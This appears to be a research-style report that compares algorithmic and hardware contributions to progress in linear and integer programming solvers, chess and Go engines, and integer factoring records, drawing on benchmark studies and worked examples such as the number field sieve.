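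The gap between algorithms and hardware looks smaller when expressed in doublings. The planning model gained about 15 doublings from algorithms and ten from hardware. Bixby's averages to 2004 correspond to nearly 12 doublings from algorithms and between ten and 11 from hardware, so the two contributed about equally. The algorithmic average somewhat favors software, because it compares the 1988 primal simplex method with whichever of three later methods was fastest on each model. Bixby acknowledged that this choice was debatable.

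These gains were a surprise, because in the mid-1980s people generally thought linear programming software had gone about as far as it could. Bixby (2022), in *Linear Programming*, describes an airline model that helped change that view. It had only 6,711 variables, but the first version of CPLEX ran for seven hours on a Cray supercomputer without finding even a feasible solution. After several failed attempts, the developers combined the dual simplex method with a better rule for choosing each step, called steepest edge. On a later workstation, the primal method took 27,765 seconds to solve the model, while the new combination took 273. The combination became the standard way to solve linear programs.

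Bixby reports that linear programming algorithms did not improve significantly between 2004 and about 2015, but that simplex methods then improved roughly threefold on large models over the next seven years.

### Comparing versions of CPLEX

For MILP, the best evidence up to 2012 comes from studies that ran old and new versions of CPLEX on large collections of models. Koch and colleagues summarise work by Bixby (2002), Bixby and colleagues (2004), Lodi (2010), and Achterberg and Wunderling (2013). The table gives the geometric mean of the speedups, which suits ratios because a tenfold gain on one model and a tenfold loss on another cancel out.

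| Study | Versions compared | Models | Mean speedup | Speedup on hard models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bixby (linear programs) | 1997 to 2001 | 677 | 2.3 | Over 20, for more than 500,000 constraints |
| Bixby and colleagues | 5.0 (1997) to 8.0 (2002) | 758 | About 12 | 528, for those that took the old version over 27 hours |
| Lodi | 1.2 (1991) to 11.0 (2007) | 1,734 | 67.9 | Not given |
| Achterberg and Wunderling | 8.0 (2002) to 12.5 (2012) | 2,928 | 4.71 | Up to 78.6 |

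Bixby estimated a much larger speedup than Lodi for the same period. In 2007 he ran 12 versions of CPLEX, from 1.2 to 11.0, on 1,892 models. He compared each version with the next, using only models that at least one of the two could solve within 30,000 seconds, and multiplied the mean speedups together. The product was over 29,000, more than 400 times Lodi's figure for the speedup from version 1.2 to 11.0 with the same time limit.

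The difference comes from the method. Version 1.2 could solve only 15 percent of Lodi's models within the time limit, while version 11.0 could solve 67 percent. The time limit therefore hides much of the speedup and makes Lodi's average too low. Bixby's chain of comparisons mostly avoids this problem, but each comparison uses a different set of models. The early speedups were measured on models that the first versions could solve, and the later ones on sets that include much harder models. Multiplying these speedups assumes that a gain on one set would carry over to the others, and Bixby calls the product a projection.

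The claim that MILP software doubled in speed every 13 months, a trend Hernandez and Brown found very regular, corresponds to a speedup factor of 29,000 over 16 years. Lodi's factor of 67.9 would instead mean a doubling about every 31 months.

Progress was also less regular from one release to the next. Version 3.0 brought a speedup of nearly 5.5 times, when the dual simplex method matured. Version 6.0 brought little or no improvement, and version 6.5, in 1998, brought a speedup of more than ten times. Bixby attributes the 1998 jump to a backlog of published theory. Researchers had worked on cutting planes and presolving for some thirty years, and in 1983 and 1987 two teams had modified commercial solvers to show that such techniques could solve models that seemed intractable. But the commercial programs kept the basic MILP methods of the 1970s. For version 6.5, the CPLEX developers systematically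 added as many of the neglected ideas as they could.

This was the largest jump in Bixby's record, but it was not a substantial discontinuity by AI Impacts' standard. Just two of the earlier releases had together made the software about 17 times faster in the seven years since 1991. At that rate, a tenfold gain is less than six years of progress, even before subtracting the time since the previous release.

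Bixby later extended the chain with versions of Gurobi. Bixby (2017), in *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming*, put the total speedup since 1991 at a factor of over 1.3 million, or 1.8 a year, and Grötschel quotes 6.4 million up to 2023. Taken at face value, these totals imply that progress had slowed to about 25 to 30 percent a year. The estimated gains between versions are rather unstable, though. Bixby put the gain from Gurobi 1.0 to 5.0 at a factor of 16.2 in 2012, 12.8 in 2015 and 9.3 in 2017, presumably because the tests had changed.

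### Solvers of 2001 against solvers of 2020

Koch and colleagues avoided chained comparisons by comparing the two ends of a 20-year period directly. They used virtual best solvers rather than following one company's product. The old one combined CPLEX 7.0, Xpress 14.10 and MOSEK 3.2, all released between 2000 and 2003. The new one combined recent versions of the same three solvers with Gurobi and COPT. MOSEK and COPT ran only on linear programs. All the solvers ran on the same eight-core desktop computer, with up to 24 hours for each instance.

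CPLEX's network simplex code gives a separate measure of hardware progress. The code had apparently not changed in 20 years, since the old and new versions took exactly the same number of steps. On 16 network problems, the old version averaged 1,146 seconds on an 870 MHz Pentium III and 56 seconds on the modern machine, so the hardware was about 20 times faster.

Both teams solved 56 of the 60 linear programs and 105 of the 339 MILP instances within a day. On these problems, the new solvers were about nine times faster for linear programs and 50 times faster for MILP. With faster hardware included, the total speedup was about 180 times for linear programs and 1,000 times for MILP. Measured in doublings of speed, algorithms contributed about three-quarters as much as hardware in linear programming and 1.3 times as much in MILP. The algorithmic gain in MILP amounts to 22 percent a year, far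 below the 80 percent in Bixby's chain.

Speedups varied widely between instances. Both teams needed about two seconds for the instance nw04, so better algorithms gave no speedup there. The instance neos-1171737 took more than 32 hours with an old solver on the Pentium III and 2.67 seconds with a new one on the modern machine, a combined speedup of nearly 44,000 times. The old solver examined 28,354 nodes, while the new one needed only the first. The largest speedups generally came from reducing the number of nodes examined. The old team solved two of the 339 instances without branching, and the new team solved 25.

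The speedup factors also leave out the instances that only the new solvers could finish. For 149 of the 240 instances in the MIPLIB 2017 benchmark set, no old solver finished within 24 hours, even on the modern computer. The new team solved 123 of these in under ten minutes each, and its geometric mean time for all 149 was 104 seconds.

Koch and colleagues declined to merge these results into one number, and showed how easily they could have inflated it. For the same solvers on the MIPLIB 2017 set, the average speedup would be 37 times if they stopped every run after an hour and counted unsolved instances as taking an hour. With a 24-hour limit, it would be 335 times. Counting each unsolved instance as ten times the 24-hour limit, a common way of penalising failures, would give 1,647, and counting it as a hundred times the limit would give 8,125.

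Several of their choices favoured the new solvers. Developers had tuned recent versions on the MIPLIB instances, and competition over benchmark results had been fierce until 2018. Koch and colleagues took the linear programs mostly from benchmarks of difficult problems, and they dropped MILP instances that the new solvers could not finish in six hours. Five instances from the 2003 collection were still unsolved despite great effort. All solvers used default settings, which may have been better tuned in the newer versions. Berthold, one of the four authors, worked for the company that sells Xpress.

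The split between hardware and software also counts any benefit from extra processor cores as algorithmic progress. The new solvers could use up to eight cores, while most of the old code could use only one, and the hardware factor of 20 comes from single-core code. However, leaving out the 149 newly solvable instances biases the MILP speedup downwards, probably by more than the extra cores inflate it.

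### How a hard problem becomes easy

Koch and colleagues describe a typical history for a single MILP instance. At first, no solver can solve it. The first solution almost always comes from a better algorithm. For some years the solution time then falls steadily, through improvements in both software and hardware, until the instance counts as easy. After that, nearly all further speedups come from hardware, so discarding easy instances raises the measured speedup from algorithms.

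The main illustration is a linear program called zib03, with about 29 million variables and 20 million constraints. When it became public in January 2008, no solver could handle it. Barrier methods needed about 256 GB of memory, which few computers had. In April 2009 Christian Bliek solved it with CPLEX by keeping part of the data outside main memory. The run took 139 days, with each step of the method taking 56 hours. About ten years later, modern software on a machine with 88 cores and two terabytes of memory solved it in 16.5 hours, 200 times faster.

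This case fits the first half of the pattern, but it is poor evidence of algorithmic progress because most of the improvement may have come from hardware. The later machine could hold the whole problem in memory and had far more cores than the eight threads Bliek used.

The evidence is better for MILP, where extra computing time alone makes little difference. Only 14 instances took the old solvers between two and 24 hours, so raising the time limit from two hours to 24 barely increased the number they solved. Supercomputers have solved some individual problems. *An overview of mathematical programming solvers* (Huang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that a parallel solver used up to 80,000 cores to solve 14 previously open instances. But for t1717, one of the five unsolved instances from 2003, even a run on 103,680 cores only found a better solution and did not prove it was the best.

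Improvements in hardware and software also reinforce each other less than they used to. Extra cores mainly let a solver examine more nodes at once, while better algorithms leave fewer nodes to examine. In the SAT experiments, by contrast, new solvers gained more from new hardware than old ones did. Koch and colleagues also expected diminishing returns from new algorithms because each added idea helped a smaller share of instances, but every release still brought significant gains.

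### Linear programs on graphics processors

As far as Koch and colleagues knew in 2020, no leading solver for linear programs or MILPs used graphics processing units (GPUs), which have thousands of cores that perform the same operation on many numbers at once. Simplex and barrier methods repeatedly solve systems of equations in which most coefficients are zero, and GPUs do this badly.

Researchers have since had more success with a different kind of algorithm, called a first-order method. One version, the primal-dual hybrid gradient method, assigns a price to each constraint. In the original diet problem, these would be prices for a unit of protein and a unit of carbohydrate. Each round has two steps:

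1. Increase the amount of any food whose nutrients are worth more than the food costs, and reduce the amount of any food whose nutrients are worth less.
2. Raise the price of any nutrient that the diet lacks, and lower the price of any nutrient that it has in excess.

The process settles at one portion of each food and a price of 1/3 for each nutrient. A portion contains three units of nutrients, so at these prices the nutrients are worth exactly what the food costs. The calculations consist mostly of multiplying the table of constraints by a list of numbers, which a GPU can split among its cores. The method may need a great many rounds, but each one takes little computation.

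Huang and colleagues describe a GPU program of this kind, cuPDLP, and a version rewritten in C that ran 50 percent faster. The C version reached the top ranks of Hans Mittelmann's public linear programming benchmark at Arizona State University, and had clear advantages over simplex and barrier methods on extremely large problems. Its answers are less exact, however. GPU solvers typically stop at an error tolerance of about one in ten thousand, so they work best where users can accept approximate solutions or the problem is numerically well behaved.

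Dividing this gain between hardware and algorithms makes little sense, because much of the new method's speed comes from GPUs, which the older methods could not use well.

MILP has benefited less from GPUs, which are fast only when their cores do the same thing, because the nodes of a search tree require different calculations. In 2023, Gurobi gave this as a reason for not using GPUs. In the conventional benchmarks that Huang and colleagues report, COPT, one of several recent Chinese solvers, ranks first for both linear programs and MILP. These rankings use default settings and include only solvers whose makers take part, and Alibaba withdrew its solver MindOpt in December 2024. They also compare solvers of the same date, so they do not measure how much faster solvers have become since 2020.

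## Chess and Go engines

Chess engines have gained about 50 rating points a year for decades. AI Impacts counts a jump as substantial if it equals at least ten years of progress at the previous rate, and no jump in chess engines has come close. Go programs also improved fairly steadily until 2015. AlphaGo, a neural-network program, and its successors then produced what may be the only jump of that size in either game.

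Games are well suited to measuring algorithmic progress because programs can play each other. A SAT instance is of little use for comparing solvers once they all finish it in a second, but testers can always match a strong engine against another strong engine.

### Elo ratings and game-tree search

Elo ratings count a win as one point and a draw as half. If player A has the rating R_A and player B has R_B, A's expected score per game is:

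E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

If A is 200 rating points ahead, the exponent is −0.5. Since 10^−0.5 is about 0.32, E is 1/1.32, or 0.76, so A should score about 76 points in 100 games. Each additional 400 rating points multiplies the ratio between the two expected scores by ten, so Elo is a logarithmic scale.

Ratings only have meaning within one pool of players. The CCRL, a group of volunteers who test engines, keeps separate lists for different variants of chess. In September 2026 the engine Stockfish 18 had 4,093 points on one list and 3,829 on another (Banks, 2026, *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*). Pohl (2026), who maintains another list, calls its unit "Celo", for computer Elo, because engines are now too strong for their ratings to correspond to human ones.

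A chess engine looks ahead through a tree of moves and replies. Where it stops, it scores the position with an evaluation function. It then works backwards from these scores, assuming that each side picks its best move. Until recently, programmers wrote the evaluation function by hand, assigning points for each piece and for features such as a safe king.

A typical chess position offers about 35 legal moves, so looking four moves ahead (two by each side) produces about 35^4, or 1.5 million, positions. Alpha-beta search skips most of them without changing the result. Suppose the engine has found that move A leaves it a pawn ahead even after the best reply. It then considers move B, and the first reply it examines wins the engine's knight. The opponent might have an even better reply, but B is already worse than A, so the engine can ignore all other replies to B.

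If an engine always tried the best moves first, alpha-beta would examine only about the square root of the total number of positions. Each extra level would multiply the work by √35, or about six, which matches the sixfold speed-up per level that Grace cites. Better software can also search deeper, for example by examining unpromising moves less thoroughly, at the risk of overlooking something.

In the 1970s, a developer of Belle, an early chess machine, played versions of it against each other to measure how search depth affected playing strength. According to Grace, each extra level of depth added about 200 rating points between ratings of 1,400 and 2,000, and less above that. If each level requires six times as much computation, a 200-point gain is about 77 points per doubling of speed, not far from the 60 points in chess programmers' folklore.

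### Fifty points a year

The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) has rated programs since the 1980s. From 1985 to 2007, the top year-end rating rose fairly smoothly, by about 50 points a year. Grace found a similar rate over four decades when she added older estimates. She thought faster computers had contributed about half of these gains, though she called the estimates very noisy.

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no discontinuity equal to ten or more years of progress in the SSDF ratings from 1984 to 2018. The series covers programs on standard hardware, so it excludes the 1997 victory of IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue over world champion Garry Kasparov. AI Impacts assumed that ratings rise linearly. Because Elo is logarithmic, a linear rise means that a program's odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially. A gain of 50 points a year multiplies those odds by about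 1.33 every year.

The largest departure from the trend line was a jump of around 250 points in 2008, equal to four years of progress at the previous rate. SSDF had moved some programs to a computer with twice the processor speed, four times as many cores and a 64-bit operating system. At the same time, a new version of the engine Rybka, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead.

The hardware change raised the average program's rating by 120 points, which leaves about 130 points for Rybka. The CCRL and CEGT lists, which did not change their hardware, also recorded large jumps at the same time, with CEGT's about 200 points. The software part of the jump was therefore worth roughly one and a half to three years of normal progress. In a comment on *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), its author, Hippke, dismissed the 2008 jump as an artefact of the SSDF list, but the jumps on the other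 two lists contradict this.

### A modern engine on old machines

In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), Hippke separated software from hardware more directly by slowing down a modern engine. Hardware overhang means that existing computers could support a much stronger result if anyone knew better algorithms. If AI had a large overhang, a single algorithmic advance could suddenly make many existing machines far more capable.

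Hippke simulated old computers by limiting how many positions Stockfish 8, a leading engine from 2016, could examine in a game and matching those limits to their processor speeds. Stockfish played about 10,000 games against slower versions of itself and older engines. Its rating fell from about 3,400 at modern speed to about 3,000 at the speed of a good home computer from 1997. It reached Kasparov's level, about 2,850, at the speed of a 486 processor sold in 1994, whereas Deep Blue had used 30 processors and 480 special-purpose chess chips.

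A year later, Hippke repeated the test using Stockfish's measured speed on various old processors instead of a general speed rating. This moved the date at which Stockfish could have reached Kasparov's level from 1994 to 1997. Ordinary home computers running the software of their day reached that level only around 2006, so the overhang was about ten years at most. The 1997 date is still rough, because the speed assigned to each year could be off by a factor of a few. A programmer could probably also have made Stockfish 8 faster on these old machines, since it was not written for them.

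The second experiment also measured how much each reduction in speed mattered:

| Positions examined per move | Rating | Points lost to the 16-fold cut |
|---|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3,302 | |
| 1.1 million | 3,205 | 97 |
| 68,000 | 2,802 | 403 |
| 4,300 | 1,903 | 899 |

Doubling the speed therefore added about 24 points at the top of this range and 225 at the bottom. The rule of thumb of 60 or 70 points per doubling holds only in the middle, so the share of progress that researchers attribute to hardware depends on where in the range they measure it.

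### Adaptation to bigger computers

The second experiment was a response to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, who wanted to know how much a massive increase in research effort could improve software. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers* (2021), he pointed out that developers design new engines for new machines. A test on modern hardware may therefore credit software with two different things, general improvement and adaptation to faster computers. He offered up to $10,000 for an experiment that would separate them with two matches:

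1. Run an old engine on the hardware of its time, and find out how little computation a new engine needs to beat it.
2. Run the new engine on modern hardware, and find out how much computation the old engine needs to compete.

In Christiano's hypothetical example, the new engine needed 1 percent of the old computer's power in the first match, and the old engine needed 10,000 times the new computer's power in the second. General improvement would then account for a factor of 100, and adaptation for another factor of 100.

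Hippke's slowed-down Stockfish roughly answers the first half of the question, but the second half was harder to answer. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), Hippke chose Rebel 6, a strong program from the 1990s, because its developer had adapted it to the interface that modern testing tools require. Rebel lost all 1,000 games against a current version of Stockfish. This result gives only a minimum for the gap, because a program that loses every game could be 1,200 rating points weaker or 2,000.

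Hippke then compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. The older version needed about 32 times as much computation to match the newer one. A good desktop processor became about eight times as fast over the same period, so software contributed about five doublings and hardware about three.

The split between hardware and software is less certain in rating points. The extra speed of the 2021 processor raised Stockfish 3's rating by 189 points. The full gap between the versions is 379 points on the CCRL rating list, which would make the hardware share 50 percent, but 631 points in Stockfish's own tests, which would make it 30 percent. The 631 figure is probably too high, because playing an engine against its own earlier versions exaggerates rating gaps. Hippke also used only games of 30 seconds or less.

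Hippke's earlier estimate in the discussion attributed 70 percent of the improvement to algorithms, but its arithmetic doesn't work. Hippke compared 700 points from software with 375 from a 400-fold increase in computing power. At 70 points per doubling, that increase would be worth about 600 points, making the split roughly even.

Nobody in these exchanges ran both of Christiano's matches with the same two engines, so the size of the adaptation effect remains unknown. Modern engines store many positions they have already analysed, and one participant expected memory to account for a large part of the effect. Hippke found that the amount of memory changed Stockfish's rating by only a few points, but didn't test amounts as small as a 1990s machine had.

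Robert Houdart, who wrote the leading engine in 2013, credited much of its strength to ideas from open-source programs. Grace found no burst of progress to support this, because the ratings had been flat since 2008. But in the comparison, Stockfish, which is open source, gained 379 points on equal hardware over the next eight years. That is about 47 points a year, nearly the historical rate for software and hardware combined.

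### How much computing power explains

A study of long-term records seems to attribute much more of the progress to hardware. For *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) collected the ratings and computing power of chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and of Go programs since 1990. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with 242 more Elo points in chess and 246 in Go, or about 73 per doubling. Differences in computing power accounted for 88 percent of the variation in chess ratings and 49 percent in Go.

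This does not mean that algorithms contributed only 12 percent of the progress in chess, because the programs that ran on faster computers were mostly newer and had better algorithms. If hardware and software had each added exactly 25 points every year, computing power would account for all of the variation but would have caused only half of the gain. Thompson and colleagues argue that experiments in these fields have shown that more computing power improves performance. That is true, and Hippke's table is one example, but it does not show that hardware caused 88 percent of the progress. They also say that their result includes the changes in algorithms needed to use the extra power.

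The chess results use the number of positions a program examines per second as the measure of computing power, but this number also rises when programmers write faster code. The results are therefore compatible with a roughly even split between hardware and software.

The lower figure for Go may mean that algorithms mattered more there. It could also reflect noisier data, because Thompson and colleagues had to infer many ratings from handicap games against humans.

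### Go before AlphaGo

Go players measure differences in strength by the number of extra stones the weaker player needs at the start for an even game. Amateur ranks, which rise from kyu to dan grades, are about one stone apart. Grace found that programs gained about one stone a year for three decades, and that hardware was again responsible for around half of the gain. Thompson and colleagues' average of 84 Elo points a year is similar, because the European rating scale they used assigns 100 points to each rank.

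Progress was less even from year to year. At the Ing Cup, a computer Go tournament that ran until 2000, the winning program played strong teenagers, who gave it a handicap. The smallest handicap at which a program had won fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year, but didn't change over another three years. The organisers changed the handicap in steps of two stones, which accounts for some of the unevenness.

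Alpha-beta search worked poorly in Go because Go has many more legal moves than chess and nobody knew how to write a good evaluation function for it. In 2006 researchers introduced a different method, Monte Carlo tree search. To judge a position, the program plays many quick, partly random games (playouts) from it to the end and counts its wins. It returns more often to moves that have done well, so it searches those most deeply. Programs using this method reached 1 dan, the level of an advanced amateur, on a small board.

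Better versions of the method could play as well with much less computation. In a 2008 experiment that Grace describes, MoGo, one of the best programs of the time, was about as strong with 64 playouts per move as a weaker program with 1,024. Each doubling of playouts then added around 100 Elo points to either program, with diminishing returns.

### AlphaGo and self-play

AlphaGo, which the company DeepMind developed, added neural networks to Monte Carlo tree search. A policy network gives each legal move a probability of being the one a strong player would choose. A value network estimates the chance of winning from a position. At each point in the tree, the search follows the move with the highest value of:

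Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average result of the move so far, P is its probability from the policy network, N is the number of times the search has visited the position, n is the number of times it has tried this move, and c is a constant. An untried move with a high P gets a large bonus. The bonus shrinks each time the search tries the move, so the choice comes to depend mainly on Q.

AlphaGo's networks learned first from human games and then from games the program played against itself. Its successor AlphaGo Zero, from 2017, used only self-play. It had a single network for both policy and value, and began by playing at random. Training repeatedly adjusted the network's move probabilities toward the search's move choices and its value estimates toward the actual results. A better network improved the search, which produced better games to learn from. DeepMind then applied the method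 to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) under the name AlphaZero.

In 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0, becoming the first program to beat a professional Go player without a handicap. In 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in history, 4–1.

The size of the discontinuity depends on whether AlphaGo's lead is measured in Elo points or handicap stones. DeepMind's tests put AlphaGo about a thousand Elo points above the strongest earlier programs. At 84 points a year, that is 12 years of progress, or roughly ten after subtracting the time since the previous records. But AlphaGo won most of its games when it gave those programs four stones, which suggests a lead of perhaps five stones, or about five years of progress.

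The case is stronger if it includes AlphaGo Zero. Thompson and colleagues give it a rating of just over 5,100, compared with 3,800 for the human champion. Programs improving at the average rate would have needed about 16 years to make that gain, but AlphaGo Zero made it within two years of the match against Lee. However, its rating depends heavily on games against DeepMind's earlier programs, which may exaggerate the gap, as in Stockfish's tests.

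The jump also reflected greater resources, not just better algorithms. Individuals, pairs and university groups had written most of the earlier programs, whereas AlphaGo had a large company's resources. Thompson and colleagues estimate that AlphaGo used at least 7,500 times as much computing power against Lee as Deep Blue had against Kasparov.

The hardware needed for training also complicates hardware overhang. In the discussion of Christiano's question, one participant pointed out that KataGo, a later neural-network program, plays at 5 dan on a single processor core with only one playout per move. Old programs could not reach that level even on large clusters. An older computer might therefore have been able to run such a network, but nobody had the hardware to train one. Christiano wanted to exclude knowledge that took large computers to produce, because including it could greatly overstate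 what human researchers had achieved.

### Neural networks in chess

The effect on chess was much smaller. In 2017 AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish 8, winning 28, drawing 72 and losing none. Its score of 64 percent corresponds to a lead of 100 Elo points, which is equal to two years of normal progress. In a later match of 1,000 games, AlphaZero won 155 and lost six, which puts its lead at only about 50 points.

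The hardware was also unequal. AlphaZero ran on chips designed for neural networks, and thousands more had generated its training games. Its network was slow but evaluated positions well, so it could win while examining about a thousandth as many positions per second as Stockfish. In January 2020, Stockfish's developers reported that version 11 was 150 points stronger than the version that had lost to AlphaZero.

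Later that year, Stockfish adopted NNUE, a neural network that runs efficiently on ordinary processors. The name reverses the initials of "efficiently updatable neural network". The first layer of the network stores a list of numbers for each type of piece on each square, and adds up the lists for the pieces on the board. When a piece moves, the engine usually only has to subtract the list for its old square and add the one for its new square. The remaining layers are small. Stockfish could therefore keep its fast alpha-beta search and replace only the evaluation function.

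Computer Chess Index (2026) rated Stockfish versions on the same processor at three time limits. Each player starts with the time shown and gains a little more after each move.

| Version | Release | 8 seconds | 60 seconds | 144 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | November 2016 | 3,032 | 3,279 | 3,309 |
| 11 | January 2020 | 3,158 | 3,383 | 3,440 |
| 12 (first with NNUE) | September 2020 | 3,326 | 3,488 | 3,530 |
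| 14 | July 2021 | 3,409 | 3,556 | 3,563 |
| 16 | June 2023 | 3,515 | 3,607 | 3,621 |
| 17 | September 2024 | 3,522 | 3,617 | 3,638 |
| 18 | January 2026 | 3,553 | 3,627 | 3,665 |

Stockfish 12 gained 168 rating points over version 11 in the fastest games and 90 in the slowest. This discontinuity was equivalent to between about one and a half and four years of progress at Stockfish's pace from version 8 to version 11. Neither AlphaZero nor NNUE comes near the ten-year threshold in chess. Older methods were already far above human level in chess, but in Go they had not yet beaten professionals on equal terms.

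### Ratings up to 2026

Version 16.1, from 2024, removed the handwritten evaluation completely, according to the chess site Lichess. Version 19 followed in September 2026. Its developers trained the network on hundreds of billions of positions that they had scored with a much larger network from Leela Chess Zero, a volunteer project based on AlphaZero's method. When engines are rated on equal hardware, the benefit of all this training computation is counted as software progress.

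Stockfish's developers report that version 19 gained up to 44 points over version 18, and they reported gains of up to 46 points each for versions 17 and 18. These figures come from matches between each version and its predecessor. Computer Chess Index measured gains of only 7 to 17 points from version 16 to version 17 and 10 to 31 points from version 17 to version 18.

In November 2026 Stockfish was rated about 3,650 on the CCRL's main list for standard chess. Its lead over other engines is small. On Banks's September list for Fischer Random chess, which shuffles the pieces' starting positions, the engine Reckless was eight points ahead of Stockfish 18, and the top eight engines were within 33 points of one another.

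Chess engines' Elo ratings have been rising more slowly. From version 16 to version 18, Stockfish gained 8 to 17 points a year on equal hardware. One likely reason is that the strongest engines draw most of their games against each other, which keeps rating gaps small even when one engine is clearly better.

Progress measured in computation shows no sign of such a slowdown up to 2024. Stockfish's developers say that version 17 can analyse games at least six times as fast as version 14 at about the same quality. That is a doubling every 15 months, compared with every 19 months between versions 3 and 13. In the three years between versions 14 and 17, Stockfish's rating in the slowest games rose by only 75 points.

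## Integer factoring

The largest number that anyone has publicly factored with a general-purpose method grew from 129 digits in 1994 to 270 digits in 2026. During that period, researchers switched to a method that in theory needs hundreds of times less computation at today's sizes. The switch changed how quickly the record grew, but the record never jumped suddenly.

Factoring a number means finding the primes that multiply to give it. Multiplying 17 by 97 to get 1,649 is easy, but going from 1,649 back to 17 and 97 takes longer, and the difference grows enormously as the numbers get larger. RSA, an encryption scheme that Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman devised in 1977, depends on this difference. The owner of a key picks two secret primes and publishes their product N together with an exponent e. To encrypt a message, written as a number m, the sender computes m^e and keeps the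 remainder after dividing by N. Decryption works the same way with a secret exponent d, which anyone who knows the two primes can easily calculate.

With the primes 17 and 97 and e = 5, the secret exponent is 1,229, because 5 × 1,229 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 16 × 96. The message 2 is encrypted as 2^5 = 32, and 32^1,229 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 17 × 97 = 1,649. Real keys normally have at least 2,048 bits, or 617 digits.

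In 1991 the company RSA published a list of challenge numbers to factor. Most of their names give the number of decimal digits, as in RSA-250, but some give the number of bits, as in RSA-896. Cryptographers use the results to recommend key lengths. Nadia Heninger, who worked on two of the records, told SciTechDaily that regular records are needed to update these recommendations.

### Two equal squares

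The best general methods all look for two different numbers whose squares leave the same remainder when divided by N. The quadratic sieve, which Carl Pomerance and others developed in the 1980s, finds them by collecting and combining many small pieces of information called relations.

Take N = 1,649. The program squares numbers just above √N, which is about 40.6, and subtracts N:

- 41² − 1,649 = 32 = 2^5
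- 42² − 1,649 = 115 = 5 × 23
- 43² − 1,649 = 200 = 2^3 × 5^2

The program keeps only smooth results, meaning those that split completely into small primes such as 2, 3 and 5. It discards the second result, which has 23 as a factor. Neither 32 nor 200 is a square, but their product, 6,400, is 80². These two results are the remainders of 41² and 43², and 41 × 43 = 1,763, which leaves a remainder of 114 when divided by 1,649. So 114² and 80² leave the same remainder when divided by 1,649.

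It follows that 1,649 divides 114² − 80², which equals (114 − 80) × (114 + 80), or 34 × 194. It divides neither 34 nor 194, so each must share a factor with it. The greatest common divisor of 34 and 1,649 is 17, and that of 194 and 1,649 is 97. Sometimes a pair of squares gives only the factors 1 and N, so the program tries another combination.

Factoring numbers of practical size takes millions of relations, too many to find the right combination by eye. The program writes each relation as a row of zeros and ones, with a one for each prime that appears an odd number of times. It then solves a system of linear equations to find a set of rows in which every column adds up to an even number. The "sieve" finds smooth values quickly. Values divisible by 5 turn up at regular intervals, here at 42 and 43, then at 47 and 48, so the program can mark them without dividing.

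### The number field sieve

The quadratic sieve's weakness is that the numbers it needs to be smooth are large, with at least about half as many digits as N. For a 250-digit N, they have about 125 digits, and very few numbers that large are smooth.

The number field sieve replaces each of them with two smaller numbers. It starts by choosing a whole number m and a polynomial f for which f(m) = N. For 1,649, one choice is m = 11 and f(x) = x³ + 2x² + 6x + 10. For each pair of small whole numbers a and b, the program then computes

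- a − 11b
- a³ + 2a²b + 6ab² + 10b³

and keeps the pair if both results are smooth. With a = −1 and b = 1, the results are −12 and 5. Two moderately sized numbers are much more likely to be smooth than a single very large one, and for large N this more than makes up for the extra condition.

The second expression comes from a number field, a number system that includes a root of f alongside the ordinary fractions. Replacing that root with m turns calculations in the number field into calculations modulo N. The program uses linear algebra to find a set of pairs whose product is a square in both systems. Replacing the root with m in the second square gives two squares that are equal modulo N, and the last step is the same as in the quadratic sieve. A good polynomial makes the numbers smaller, so teams attempting factoring records use a lot of computing time to choose one.

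The number field sieve took years to become practical. The lecture slides *The Number Field Sieve* date John Pollard's first version, which used cubic integers, to 1988. They credit the general method to many contributors between 1990 and 1993. A faster way of solving the linear system on many computers followed in 1994.

### What an extra ten digits cost

The number of steps the number field sieve needs grows roughly in proportion to

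exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

where 1.923 is the cube root of 64/9. This leaves out lower-order terms, so it is useful for comparing numbers of similar size but not for predicting how long a computation will take.

For RSA-250, ln N is 574.1 and ln ln N is 6.353, so the exponent is 1.923 × 8.311 × 3.430 = 54.82. For RSA-260, ln N is 597.2 and ln ln N is 6.392, so the exponent is 1.923 × 8.421 × 3.444 = 55.77. The difference is 0.95, so the ten extra digits should multiply the work by e^0.95, or about 2.6. Emmanuel Thomé, a member of the team that factored RSA-250, gave a similar estimate of "roughly three times" in Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* (2026). For the previous step, from RSA-240 to RSA-250, the formula predicts a factor of 2.7, but the reported computing time tripled.

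The corresponding formula for the quadratic sieve is exp(√(ln N × ln ln N)). At 129 digits, the two formulas give amounts of computation within about 20 percent of each other. By these formulas, the quadratic sieve needs about 260 times as much computation as the number field sieve at 250 digits. The number field sieve therefore has almost no advantage at the sizes where researchers first used it, but its advantage grows with the size of the number.

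### A bend in the record

The table shows some of the records for numbers without a special form that makes them easier to factor.

| Number | Date | Digits | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-129 | April 1994 | 129 | Quadratic sieve |
| RSA-130 | April 1996 | 130 | Number field sieve |
| RSA-155 | August 1999 | 155 | Number field sieve |
| RSA-768 | December 2009 | 232 | Number field sieve |
| RSA-240 | December 2019 | 240 | Number field sieve |
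| RSA-250 | February 2020 | 250 | Number field sieve |
| RSA-260 | September 2026 | 260 | Number field sieve on GPUs |
| RSA-896 | September 2026 | 270 | Number field sieve on GPUs |

About 600 volunteers, who contributed relations over the internet, took some eight months to factor RSA-129. Two years later, another team factored RSA-130 with the newer number field sieve in a fraction of the computer time, but this raised the record by only one digit.

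The quadratic sieve passed 100 digits in 1988, and the record grew by about five digits a year from then until the number field sieve took over. From 1996 to 2009, it grew by more than seven digits a year. Faster computers and larger budgets also contributed, but the number field sieve needed less computation for each extra digit than the quadratic sieve would have.

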